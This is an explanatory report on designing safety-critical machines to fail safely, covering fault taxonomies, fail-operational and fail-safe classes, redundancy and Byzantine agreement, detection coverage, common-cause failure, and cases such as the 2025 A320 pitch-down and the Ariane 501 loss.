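# Designing safety-critical autonomous systems to fail safely, and whether failure can be a design goal

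## What does it mean for a system to fail safely?

Fail-safe design means choosing in advance what a machine will do when part of it breaks. Engineers apply it to safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people. These include railway signalling, flight controls, nuclear reactors, medical pumps and, more recently, self-driving cars. Designers can't keep every part from breaking, but they can often make the machine stop, go silent, slow down or hand control to someone else when a part does break.

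The railway signal is the classic example. In one old type, a pivoted arm beside the track means "stop" when it is horizontal and "clear" when it points upwards. An electromagnet holds the arm up against its own weight. If the current fails, gravity brings the arm down to "stop". The signal needs power only to show "clear", so a dead battery, a broken wire or a blown fuse makes the train wait. Railways also have a rule that drivers must treat a signal that is dark or makes no sense as "stop".

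### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard definitions. A failure is an externally visible event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

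In a railway signal, the fault might be corrosion that breaks a wire. The magnet that holds up the arm then loses its current even though the line ahead is free, and this wrong internal state is the error. The failure occurs when the arm drops and shows "stop" to a driver who should have seen "clear". A signal that drops to "stop" when it loses power has therefore failed, but in the way its designers chose.

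A fault, the error it causes and the resulting failure can occur far apart in time. Cracked insulation may remain a dormant fault, with no effect, until it rains. The next reading may overwrite a wrong value in a computer's memory before the value does any harm. Fault tolerance is the ability to keep giving correct service when a part is faulty, by preventing the fault from causing a failure. For example, a signal with two wires to its magnet keeps its arm up when one wire breaks.

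Failures also differ in kind. A signal may stick in one position, go dark, change too late, or show "clear" when a train is just beyond it. Avizienis and colleagues sort failures by whether the content or the timing is wrong, whether the service halts or turns erratic, and whether all users see the same thing. The hardest case for a designer is arbitrary failure, in which a component may do anything, including sending plausible but different outputs to different receivers. Every system designed to fail in a particular way is a version of what Avizienis and colleagues call a "fail-controlled" system, which fails only in the modes that its specification describes, and only to an acceptable extent.

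### Why a reliable machine can be unsafe

The same paper defines reliability as continuity of correct service and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Improving one does not necessarily improve the other, as two cases show.

A system can be safe without being reliable or useful. A locomotive that never starts is completely unreliable, but it will never run anyone over. Likewise, a railway with every signal stuck at "stop" has no collisions, but it carries no passengers.

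A system can be dangerous even when every part works and the program matches its specification. For example, the controller of a level crossing on a double-track line might be specified to lower the barriers when a train approaches and raise them when that train has passed. It works correctly for years, until two trains approach from opposite directions. The barriers rise behind the first train and a car drives out in front of the second, because the specification didn't account for a second train.

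Whether the crossing controller failed depends on the definition of failure. An engineer who tests it against its written requirements will find nothing wrong. Avizienis and colleagues would still call it a failure, because their definition includes both services that don't comply with their specification and services whose specification didn't adequately describe what the system was for. The car industry has a separate standard for each problem: ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns faults in electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns inadequate specifications and the limits of the technology. The distinction matters because terms such as "fail-safe" describe behaviour after a fault, so a fail-safe version of this controller would still have raised the barriers.

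A safe system can still carry some risk. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe. Engineers accept risk below some threshold. The standard counts only injury to people as harm, so a design that wrecks the car but leaves its occupants unhurt counts as a good result.

### Component, machine and socio-technical system

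Avizienis and colleagues describe a system as a set of components, each of which is itself a system, down to the level where further detail stops mattering. A component's failure is therefore a fault in the system that contains it.

Three levels are enough for most purposes. A component is a part such as a relay, a sensor, a motor or a computer. A machine is the whole that somebody operates, such as a signal, a car or an aircraft. A socio-technical system is the machine together with its operators, maintainers, bystanders, organisations, infrastructure and rules. A stuck relay is a component failure and a fault in the signal. When the signal then drops to "stop", that is a machine failure and a fault in the railway. Trains begin to queue, a signaller starts telephoning, and drivers may get written orders to pass the failed signal slowly. Whether the railway copes depends on the timetable,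 the radio and the training of its staff, all of which are outside the signal.

The consequences of a failure also depend on the level of the system where it occurs. A relay with a wrong output is a maintenance job. But Gerstinger, Kantz and Scherrer point out that a wrong output from an interlocking, the system that controls the signals and switches on a stretch of line, can in the worst case lead to a train collision.

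Even the meaning of "tolerance" depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A technician's repair of a signal is not fault tolerance in the signal, because it needs somebody from outside. Avizienis and colleagues observe that if the boundary is wide enough to include the technician, repair is one of the ways the larger system tolerates faults. Anyone who claims that something "fails safely" therefore needs to specify which level of the system they mean.

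### What a safe state is a state of

To fail safely, a machine must be able to reach a safe state, which engineers have often described as a mode of the equipment, such as "system off". Hermann Kopetz, a computer scientist known for his work on real-time systems, disagreed. According to *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022), he held that a safe state is a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer that controls it.

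In railway signalling, the controlled object is the traffic. If the signalling computer crashes and every signal changes to "stop", the trains halt and the situation is safe. If the signals instead stay as they were, some at "clear", the situation is dangerous. The computer has crashed in the same way in both cases, so its condition cannot determine whether the failure is safe.

Stolte and colleagues, who are German automotive engineers, define a safe state broadly as one in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. They add that judging this often requires looking at neighbouring systems. For example, a car that pulls over after a fault is safe only if the drivers behind it can adapt. For the same reason, the "minimal risk condition", the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle is meant to reach when it cannot finish its trip, is not automatically safe.

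A state can also be safe for only a limited time. When a hospital infusion pump detects a fault, it may stop pumping and sound an alarm, which is safe as long as a nurse arrives before the patient needs more of the drug.

### Four ways to fail

Stolte and colleagues wrote their taxonomy because the existing vocabulary was confused. They listed more than twenty publications on automated vehicles that used terms such as "fail-operational" without defining them, and they found no definitions in ISO 26262 either. Their taxonomy derives five classes from four questions, asked in a fixed order: whether a fault is present, whether the system is still in a safe state, whether it still provides its specified function, and whether it performs at least as well as a fault-free system is expected to, the level they call nominal performance.

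| Class | Fault present | Safe state kept | Function provided | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | No | Yes | Yes | Nominal or better |
| Fail-operational | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nominal or better |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Yes | Yes | Below nominal |
| Fail-safe | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Fail-unsafe | Yes | No | Yes or no | Irrelevant |

They also put this in symbols. Let *f* be a particular combination of faults. The operability *o(f)* equals 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state without providing its function, and −1 otherwise. The system is fail-safe if *o(f)* = 0 and fail-unsafe if *o(f)* = −1. If *o(f)* = 1, the system is fail-operational when its available performance is at or above nominal, and fail-degraded when it is below nominal.

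A system is fail-safe only for particular combinations of faults, and it may be fail-unsafe for others. A machine with twenty distinct possible faults has 2²⁰ combinations of them, more than a million, and a single combination that the design does not cover is enough to make it wrong to call the whole system fail-safe. Car makers commonly assume that only one fault occurs at a time. This keeps the analysis manageable, but their fail-safe label then does not cover two faults at once.

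The table omits "fail-silent", which describes a component that gives either a correct output or none. Stolte and colleagues left the term out on purpose, partly because other writers do not separate it sharply from "fail-safe", and partly because they doubt that total silence exists. When a continuously active system goes quiet, the quiet carries information, and a stability control system that shuts down usually lights a warning lamp. These are fair points, but the term is worth keeping because it describes a component's output, whereas "fail-safe" describes the resulting risk. For example, a signal lamp that goes dark is silent, but whether that is safe depends on the drivers' rules for dark signals.

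A single steering system can show all four. In steer-by-wire, no mechanical column connects the steering wheel to the road wheels. A computer calculates the torque needed, and in Stolte and colleagues' example, two electric motors, A and B, push the steering rack together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car needs 10 units of torque to meet its specification.

Motor A develops a fault, and a protective circuit cuts its torque to zero, making the motor fail-silent. Stolte and colleagues would call it fail-safe for this fault, since it has stopped performing its function and is in a defined condition. The effect on the steering depends on motor B. If B can supply 10 units alone, the steering is fail-operational and the driver need not notice anything. If each motor supplies only 6, the pair could supply 12 before the fault, more than the nominal 10, but now only 6 remain. The steering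 is then fail-degraded if 6 units are enough to drive safely, perhaps at lower speed, and fail-unsafe if they are not.

Suppose instead that both motors fail and steering is lost. If this happens in a parked car and a lockout then keeps the car from moving off, the steering is fail-safe. If it happens at speed on a bend, the steering is fail-unsafe unless something else, such as the brakes, can stop the car before it leaves its lane.

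A failed motor that goes silent also cannot counteract the healthy one. If motor A had jammed and kept pushing left with 6 units while motor B pushed right with 6, the net torque would have been zero, and motor B would have been useless even though it still worked.

The taxonomy's second worked example is an SAE Level 4 automated vehicle, which drives itself within set conditions without a human as a fallback. Its normal driving software plans the route ahead and continually sends an emergency path, with a maximum speed for each point, to a separate system called Safe Halt. Safe Halt stores that path, monitors it with its own obstacle detection, and can stop the car along it. A selector passes on either the normal or the emergency trajectory, depending on the health of the subsystems.

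Here performance means the number of missions the car can carry out and how well it does them. Faults that leave every mission available at full quality make the car fail-operational, and faults that rule out some missions or lower their quality make it fail-degraded. Once no mission is possible, the car can still be fail-safe. The normal software may still be able to steer it to a stop, or that software may be fail-unsafe, with *o(f)* = −1, and Safe Halt stops the car instead, so that the vehicle as a whole scores 0. A machine can thus be fail-safe even when its most important part is fail-unsafe. This requires the selector between the normal software and Safe Halt to be fail-operational, because if the selector fails when Safe Halt is needed, Safe Halt cannot take over.

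Stolte and colleagues presume that the place where the car stops is a safe state, and say that proving it needs further research. They had not tried the taxonomy in industrial series development, and they wonder whether faults in a real, complex system can be separated and counted as the definitions require. That doubt seems justified, because a camera that slowly fogs over has no obvious moment at which the fault begins. The taxonomy is still useful for making people state which fault, which function and which level they mean.

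### Conflicting names

Other sources use the same terms with different meanings, especially "fail-safe". In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) sorted 24 principles from the safety literature into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. "Safe fail" is their name for what most engineers call fail-safe, a system that behaves safely after a component or the whole has failed. According to Stolte and colleagues, they then use "fail-safe" for a system "designed not to fail". The two meanings are close to opposites, since only the first allows for failure, and a customer told that a product is "fail-safe" might reasonably understand either.

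Other, smaller differences between definitions can also mislead. For Avizienis and colleagues, a fail-safe system is one whose failures are all minor to an acceptable extent, so the harm they cause is about as great as the benefit of correct service. That definition doesn't require the system to stop. The International Atomic Energy Agency, as Stolte and colleagues summarise it, uses the term for a failure that leads directly to a safe condition, and holds that a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and situation, which is very close to their own view. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (Dantas and Nigam, 2021) ranks the terms from weakest to strongest: fail-silent, then fail-safe, which adds a switch to a safe state, then fail-operational. The ranking is convenient for assigning requirements to a car's functions,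 but it suggests that higher is always better. A fail-operational paper shredder, for example, could keep running after a fault while someone's hand is near the blades.

"Fail-operational" also has conflicting definitions. Kopetz applied it to systems that keep up a minimal level of service after a failure, but Stolte and colleagues classify such systems as only fail-degraded. Two engineers could therefore sign a contract for a fail-operational brake while expecting it to perform quite differently after a failure.

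The rest of this report uses four terms as in the steering example. A fail-silent system produces correct output or none. A fail-safe system goes to a safe state when a stated kind of fault occurs. A fail-degraded system continues with reduced performance, and a fail-operational system continues at full performance after a stated number of faults.

### Machines with no safe state in reach

Switching off when in doubt would work as a general rule only if every machine had a safe state within easy reach. Trains come close to meeting this condition. A train with its brakes on stops and stays there, supported by the ground, on track that the signals keep clear of other trains. The brakes can work on the same principle as the signal arm, with air pressure holding them off so that a burst pipe applies them.

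An aircraft in flight, unlike a train, cannot reach a safe state by shutting down. Its safe state is at rest on the ground, which may be hours away if it is over an ocean. Getting there requires lift, control and usually thrust, which a shutdown would remove. If the flight control system switched itself off on detecting a fault, everyone on board would die. Designers therefore include spare computers, power supplies and actuators to keep at least a minimal service going through a failure.

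The two differ in how easily they can reach a safe state. That depends on how long it takes, which functions must keep working until then, and how risky the transition is. It can also vary with circumstances for the same machine. A train is safe once it stops in open country, but may not be if it stops in a long tunnel with a carriage on fire. A car falls somewhere between a train and an aircraft, since it can stop within seconds but needs working steering and brakes to do so, and a place to stop other than the middle lane.

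A safe state can become harder to reach when designers change another part of the system. In a car with conventional brakes, the computer that prevents skidding need only be fail-silent: it can switch off when it detects a fault, because the ordinary brakes still work. Steer-by-wire removes the steering column, so there is no mechanical backup, and the electronics have to keep working, at full or reduced performance, until the car has stopped. Designers have a financial reason to remove mechanical backups, since spare electronics keep getting cheaper relative to mechanical parts. Even where the backup remains, a sudden return to plain brakes may itself be hazardous for a driver who has grown used to the computer's help.

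Shutting down can still be a safe response for an individual component of an aircraft. If one of several flight control computers detects its own fault, it can stop sending commands while the others continue to control the aircraft.

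## Why make a faulty component go silent?

A faulty flight control computer that keeps sending commands is harder for the other computers to handle than one that stops. The system must first detect that some commands are wrong and identify which computer sent them, and by then the aircraft may already have responded. Engineers therefore often design a component to go silent when it becomes faulty, even though the system then loses whatever the component could still do.

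### What a faulty component does to its neighbours

A plausible wrong value is more dangerous than an absurd one. If a car's speed sensor reports 900 km/h, a simple range check in the brake controller can reject the reading. But a reading of 60 km/h when the car is travelling at 90 km/h passes the check. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, the controller then allows less than half the distance the car needs, and the car may hit an obstacle even though every part except the sensor works correctly.

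A faulty component can also send different values to different receivers. A worn output circuit, for example, may produce a voltage halfway between the levels for 0 and 1, so that one receiver reads 0 and another reads 1. If the two receivers control the left and right brakes, the car brakes on one side only.

Early work on fault tolerance mostly assumed simple faults, such as a wire stuck permanently at 0 or 1. In *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control* (1978), Wensley, Lamport and colleagues considered most of those assumptions out of date because modern chips could fail in complex ways with very subtle effects. They therefore assumed nothing about how a unit in their aircraft computer, SIFT, might fail, and distinguished only between failed and non-failed units. A design that tolerates arbitrary failures also tolerates every milder kind, but it needs more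 hardware.

### Components that stop

A failure is easiest to handle when the component stops cleanly. In *Fail-Stop Processors*, Schlichting and Schneider (1983) based a design method on an idealised processor that responds to any internal failure by halting before the effects are visible outside it.

Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* lists three properties of a fail-stop processor. It halts instead of making a wrong change that other processors might see. Other processors can detect that it has halted. A predefined part of its storage survives the failure, and the others can still read it.

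The last two properties matter when another processor has to take over. If a hospital infusion pump's main processor halts halfway through a dose, its replacement needs to detect the halt and determine how much of the drug the patient has already received. A processor that is only fail-silent guarantees neither. Other processors may be unable to tell whether it has halted or is just slow. A common remedy is to have each processor send a message at fixed intervals, so that the others can treat it as failed after, say, three missed messages. According to one author in the survey by Stolte and colleagues, a fail-silent system should also stop reacting to its inputs.

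No real processor is perfectly fail-stop, since the fault may be in the circuits that should detect it. Schlichting and Schneider therefore aimed for processors that are fail-stop "with high probability".

### How many copies are enough?

The number of copies a system needs to survive *f* faulty units depends on how those units can fail.

If faulty units only stop, and the others detect this, a system needs *f* + 1 units to survive *f* faults, because one working unit can do the job. For example, it needs two units to survive one fault.

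Two units are no longer enough if a faulty one can produce wrong outputs. If one computer commands a brake pressure of 40 and the other commands 70, the two numbers don't show which is right. A third computer can break the tie by majority vote. In general, the correct outputs must outnumber the *f* wrong ones, which takes 2*f* + 1 units. This count assumes that the voter itself works and that all healthy units give the same answer, which requires them to start from the same state and receive the same inputs. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* describes ways to organise such copies, both for units that stop and for units that fail arbitrarily.

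Giving all the units the same input is harder than it seems, because the source of the input may also be faulty and send them different values. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents this problem as a story about generals who surround a city and communicate only by messenger, while traitors among them try to prevent agreement. The term "Byzantine failure" comes from that story. The paper proves that with unsigned messages, agreement despite *f* traitors requires at least 3*f* + 1 generals.

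The easiest case to follow has three participants, one of them a traitor, and it applies equally to brakes. Suppose a sensor computer S sends either "brake" or "coast" to computers L and R, which control the left and right brakes and then compare what they received. If L and R are both healthy, they must do the same thing, and if S is healthy, they must do what S sent.

Now suppose that L receives "brake" from S, while R reports having received "coast". Either R is faulty and misreporting, or S is faulty and sent them different values. If R is faulty, L must brake, because S is healthy and sent "brake". L receives the same messages in both cases, so it must brake in both. If S is faulty, R did receive "coast" from S and must coast by the same argument, so two healthy computers do opposite things. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments like this one, because they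 have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, but a rigorous proof exists for this case.

A fourth computer, M, solves the problem. S sends its value to L, R and M. Each of them passes what it received to the other two, then acts on the majority of its three values. If S is healthy and M is faulty, L has "brake" from S and R and perhaps "coast" from M, so it brakes, and so does R. If S is faulty and sends "brake" to L and R but "coast" to M, all three have two "brakes" and one "coast", so they all brake. If a message is missing, the receiver substitutes a preset default value.

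This solution assumes that messages arrive unaltered, that each receiver can identify the sender, and that a receiver can detect a missing message. Surviving two faults requires seven computers and a further round of exchanges. Lamport and colleagues show that rough agreement, such as getting the generals to attack within ten minutes of one another, is just as hard to reach as exact agreement. Signatures that nobody can forge make the problem easier, because a faulty computer can then no longer misreport what another one sent. With signed messages, the problem is solvable for any number of generals and traitors.

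| How faulty units behave | Units for *f* faults | For one fault | For two faults | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They only stop | *f* + 1 | 2 | 3 | Others detect the stop, and any survivor can do the job |
| They may give wrong outputs | 2*f* + 1 | 3 | 5 | A trusted voter, and the same inputs for all healthy units |
| They may send conflicting, unsigned messages | 3*f* + 1 | 4 | 7 | Messages arrive, receivers know the sender and notice missing messages |

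Voting depends on agreement, so a designer cannot simply choose between the number of computers each requires. Three computers with a trusted voter can tolerate a wrong output from one of them only if something else has already ensured that all three work from the same input. Without that safeguard, a single faulty sensor may be able to send the computers different inputs and make them disagree.

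### A self-checking pair, step by step

Going from four units to two saves a lot on an aircraft, where every computer adds weight, cost and maintenance. To get that saving, designers have to make each unit stop reliably when it goes wrong. One common way is to use a self-checking pair, which has two processors, a comparator and a cut-off switch, with a second pair on standby. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this design might handle a fault in a brake controller.

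1. Processors A1 and A2 receive the same inputs and run the same program in step with each other. Both should calculate a brake pressure of 40.
2. A stray particle flips one bit in A2's memory, changing a 0 to a 1, and A2 produces 104 instead. In binary, 40 and 104 differ by a single digit.
3. Before either result leaves the pair, the comparator checks them against each other and finds a mismatch.
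4. The comparator opens the cut-off switch, which disconnects the pair from the brakes.
5. The standby pair, B1 and B2, has been receiving the same inputs and doing the same calculation without sending its result. When the regular message from the first pair fails to arrive, the standby connects its own output.

The comparator can't determine which of the two processors was right, and it doesn't have to, because the design silences both the healthy A1 and the faulty A2. Surviving one fault therefore takes four processors, one more than a majority vote would need. In return, the brakes need no voter and can act on any value they receive.

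Programmers use the same idea inside a single computer's memory. *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (Pont, 2025), a message to an engineering mailing list, describes storing each important variable alongside a copy with all its bits inverted. A mismatch shows that one of them has changed, but the program needs a third copy to recover the right value.

The extra parts can fail too. If the comparator sticks at "equal", the pair behaves normally until the processors disagree, so designers need to test the comparator regularly by feeding it a deliberate mismatch. The switch should need power to stay closed, for the same reason that a signal arm should need power to show "clear". The standby also needs regular tests, because it could break unnoticed before it is needed. Nothing checks the wiring after the comparator, where a correct result can still turn into a wrong or ambiguous voltage.

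A comparator also needs a rule for when two outputs count as equal. Two processors with identical inputs can match bit for bit. If each reads its own sensor, their answers will always differ slightly, so the comparator needs a tolerance wide enough to keep healthy pairs connected but narrow enough to catch real errors.

A self-checking pair cannot catch a mistake that both processors make. If the program contains a design error that turns 40 into 104, both processors produce 104 and the comparator passes it on. The comparison would never have caught the error in the level-crossing controller that raised its barriers in front of a second train. A design error shared by both processors is one form of common-cause failure, which also destroyed the Ariane 501 rocket in 1996.

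Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) note in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* that DO-178B, a software standard for aviation, discourages relying mainly on having two teams write different programs, because the effect of this technique is very hard to quantify. They also ask what a system should do when two different channels disagree. Two independently written driving programs might choose to pass a parked van on different sides, or one might wait behind it, without either being faulty.

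### Why detection matters more than duplication

Having two units that are unlikely to fail at once makes a system safe only if the system detects the first failure. Detection coverage, *c*, is the share of faults that the system detects in time to act on them.

Take two active units, either of which can do the whole job alone. Each fails at a constant rate λ, so over a short time *t* the chance that a particular unit fails is about λ*t*. The system can fail in two ways. One unit may fail without detection, and its wrong output then causes the system to fail even though the other unit is healthy. There are two units, so the chance of this is about 2λ*t*(1 − *c*). Or both units may fail, which has a chance of about (λ*t*)² if their failures are independent. Together:

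chance of system failure ≈ 2λ*t*(1 − *c*) + (λ*t*)²

Suppose that λ*t* is 0.0001 and that the system detects 99% of faults. The first term is then 0.000002 and the second is 0.00000001, so an undetected fault in one unit is 200 times as likely to bring down the system as a failure of both units. A single unit has a 0.0001 chance of failing, so duplication makes the system about 50 times safer. Counting only the second term would give a factor of 10,000.

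| Detection coverage | One undetected failure | Both units fail | Compared with a single unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0002 | 0.00000001 | Twice as likely to fail |
| 50% | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | About the same |
| 99% | 0.000002 | 0.00000001 | About 50 times safer |
| 99.9% | 0.0000002 | 0.00000001 | Nearly 500 times safer |
| 99.995% | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 | About 5,000 times safer |

When coverage is below about 50%, adding a second unit makes the system more likely to fail, because the unit is another source of wrong outputs. A third unit also adds risk, even at 99% coverage, if any undetected fault can still bring down the system. The chance of failure is then about 0.000003, which is 50% higher than with two units. Raising coverage from 99% to 99.9%, however, cuts the risk for two units almost tenfold.

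A third unit is worth having if the system uses it to expose errors. With a perfect majority vote, the system fails only if at least two of the three units fail, which has a probability of about 3(λ*t*)², or 0.00000003. The vote blocks a faulty unit's wrong output whether or not that unit detects its own fault.

The formula treats failures as independent, leaves out repair, and takes *c* as known. In practice, *c* is an estimate that depends on which faults the designers thought of, and it is especially hard to estimate for machine-learning components, whose failures are difficult to predict. Still, the main lesson holds up well. Törngren and colleagues likewise call it essential that an automated car detect critical errors with high probability, since an undetected error puts the car in a hazardous situation with unknown consequences.

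### The A320 pitch-down of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, the nose of an Airbus A320 dropped without any command from the pilots while the plane was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather. The plane, JetBlue Flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark, lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) record, as reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search site.

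According to the airline's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, technical support used the flight data to identify one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers, ELAC 2, as the cause, and mechanics replaced it. The elevators are the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down, and the ailerons are the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft.

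On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that it had analysed a recent event and found that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Daniels, writing for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association of engineers, reports that Airbus had found a recent ELAC software release susceptible to single event upsets, in which one high-energy particle flips one bit. The brake example above involves the same kind of fault.

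The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive the same day. Airlines had to replace or modify each affected computer, version ELAC B L104, before the aircraft's next flight. The replacement was version L103+. The only exception allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026), which superseded the emergency directive in July, describes the worst case as an uncommanded elevator movement that might exceed what the aircraft's structure can bear.

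Aviation News' *Airbus Calls for Urgent Safety Measures After Solar Radiation Risk Found* (2025) put the number of jets involved at about 6,000, more than half the global fleet. The share was smaller in the United States, where the FAA's version of the order, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), covered 2,007 aircraft. The FAA estimated that about 550 of them might need the change, and that each would take three hours of work at a labour cost of $255.

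The cause of the nose drop is less certain than the scale of this response suggests. In July 2026, EASA still described the ELAC malfunction as only a "possible contributing factor", and its directive did not mention radiation. The NTSB record lists a concern with the design of the ELAC software as a possible factor and the investigation as ongoing. Based on preliminary data, France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reports in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the nose went down for about four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that this "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover", when control passes from one of these computers to another.

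According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, the passengers' lawyers note that the French investigators, the BEA, pointed to a switchover and did not list radiation as a likely cause. They also allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring autopilot problem during switchovers. But the BEA's sentence gives only the timing of the nose drop, not the cause. Corrupted data could have led to the switchover, or the switchover itself could have gone wrong. Determining which happened requires a timeline from inside the computers, which the investigators have not published.

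If Airbus's explanation is right, the event shows why a faulty component has to go silent quickly. A computer used corrupted data, and the aircraft moved before anything stopped the wrong command. The autopilot corrected the error and the aircraft recovered, but too late to prevent harm to 22 people. A fault detected after five seconds counts as covered only if the aircraft can safely wait that long. A spare ELAC running the same software would have had the same weakness, which helps explain why the regulators wanted the affected version out of service before the next flight.

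Another engineer in the *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* discussion points to long-standing aviation guidance that suggests guarding against flipped bits with error-detecting codes and triple copies of critical data. Airbus did not explain in its statement why the affected software was vulnerable.

### When the system needs the silent part

A component can safely go silent only if the rest of the system can do without it. Stolte and colleagues observe that when a subsystem goes silent, the larger system loses that subsystem's function unless a redundant part provides it. This is why an anti-skid computer can safely switch off but the only computer in a steer-by-wire car cannot.

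Whether a component should go silent can also change during a single journey. Suppose an aircraft has two flight control computers and no mechanical backup. If one detects a possible memory error, it should disconnect, because the other can fly the aircraft. But if the other has already failed, disconnecting would certainly leave the aircraft without control, whereas the error might be a false alarm or affect only a cabin display. A designer might reasonably have the remaining computer keep running and warn the pilots.

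## Why can components that fail as designed still cause a disaster?

A component that shuts itself down usually has no information about the condition of the rest of the system. Its designers chose that response years earlier, assuming that something else would take over. If nothing can, the component may do what they intended and still bring down the system around it. This happened to a European rocket in 1996, to British air traffic control in 2023 and, with some qualifications, to the Spanish and Portuguese power grid in 2025.

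### Safety as a property of the whole system

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce accidents however careful their designers and operators are. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack. If a sorting machine breaks in a post office, which is loosely coupled, letters pile up and staff can sort them by hand. In a tightly coupled system such as a chemical reactor, a stuck valve may leave operators only minutes to work out what is wrong.

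Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent. He also warned that safety devices can make matters worse, because each adds a part that can interact with the others.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen when people and automatic controllers fail to keep a process within safe limits. A controller can do this in four ways: it can fail to give a command the process needs, give one when it is dangerous, give one at the wrong time, or stop one too soon or too late. None of these requires a broken part. The level-crossing controller that raised its barriers in front of a second train gave a command at the wrong time, although all its parts worked.

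*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes safety in this tradition as an emergent property, easy to describe for the whole system but needlessly hard to describe in terms of its parts. Similarly, a traffic jam has a length and a speed, but nobody could find it by inspecting the cars one at a time.

Perrow thought society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power, because their accidents were unavoidable and catastrophic. Leveson instead thinks engineers can find many unsafe interactions in advance and design controls against them.

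Reliability engineers, who study how and how often parts fail, have a good reply to both. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they list the ways each part can fail and trace what would follow. In a fault tree, they start from an accident, such as a collision between two trains, and work backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. These methods lead to specific changes, such as a second brake pipe or a relay that opens when it loses power, whereas a designer can't tell what to change from the claim that safety is a property of the whole. A list of famous disasters also makes component analysis look less useful than it is, because investigators don't write reports on the accidents that a better relay prevented.

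Component analysis works well when engineers know how each part fails and the parts fail separately. It works less well when every part meets its specification but the combination is dangerous. It can also mislead engineers who multiply the small failure probabilities of several parts and dismiss the risk because the result is tiny. Kroll and colleagues trace criticism of this habit to Perrow. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent.

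### Common-cause failure

In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail. For example, a flood may reach both the main pump and the spare, or one technician may make the same mistake on both. Identical computers, such as those in a self-checking pair, can share a program error.

Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. Let *q* be the chance that one unit fails during a mission, and let β be the share of those failures whose cause also disables the other unit. If the system detects every failure, it is lost only when both units fail:

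chance that both fail ≈ β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

Suppose that each unit has a 0.001 chance of failing. The results for different values of β are as follows.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that both units fail | Compared with a single unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000001 | 1,000 times safer |
| 1% | 0.000011 | About 90 times safer |
| 10% | 0.0001 | About 10 times safer |
| 100% | 0.001 | No safer |

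Even a β of 1% removes most of the benefit of a backup. The value of β depends on the kind of fault. Two computers in separate rooms with separate power supplies may have a β close to zero for power cuts, but if they run the same program on the same inputs, their β for program errors is close to 100%.

### Ariane 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. An inquiry board appointed by the French and European space agencies traced the loss to the two inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The units had identical hardware and software, and one ran alongside the other as a backup.

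Their software came largely from Ariane 4, an earlier and slower rocket. It included a routine that aligned the units before lift-off and kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight. This had allowed a quick restart on Ariane 4 after a late halt in the countdown, but it served no purpose on Ariane 5.

The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large. The conversion caused a software exception, an error that interrupts a program. The specification required a unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, storing the details and shutting down its processor.

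The backup unit shut down first. The active unit shut down for the same reason within a fraction of a second, leaving the rocket's main computer with nothing to switch to. The active unit had also sent diagnostic data over the line that normally carried measurements, and the main computer treated part of it as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply into the airflow, began to break up, and self-destructed as designed.

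Shutting down the unit made sense for the faults its designers had in mind. A random hardware fault, such as a failed chip, will probably affect only one unit, so the best response is to stop that unit and use the other. But a program error that shuts down one unit will also shut down an identical unit with the same inputs. The board criticised a design practice that dealt only with random hardware faults and treated software as correct until someone showed otherwise.

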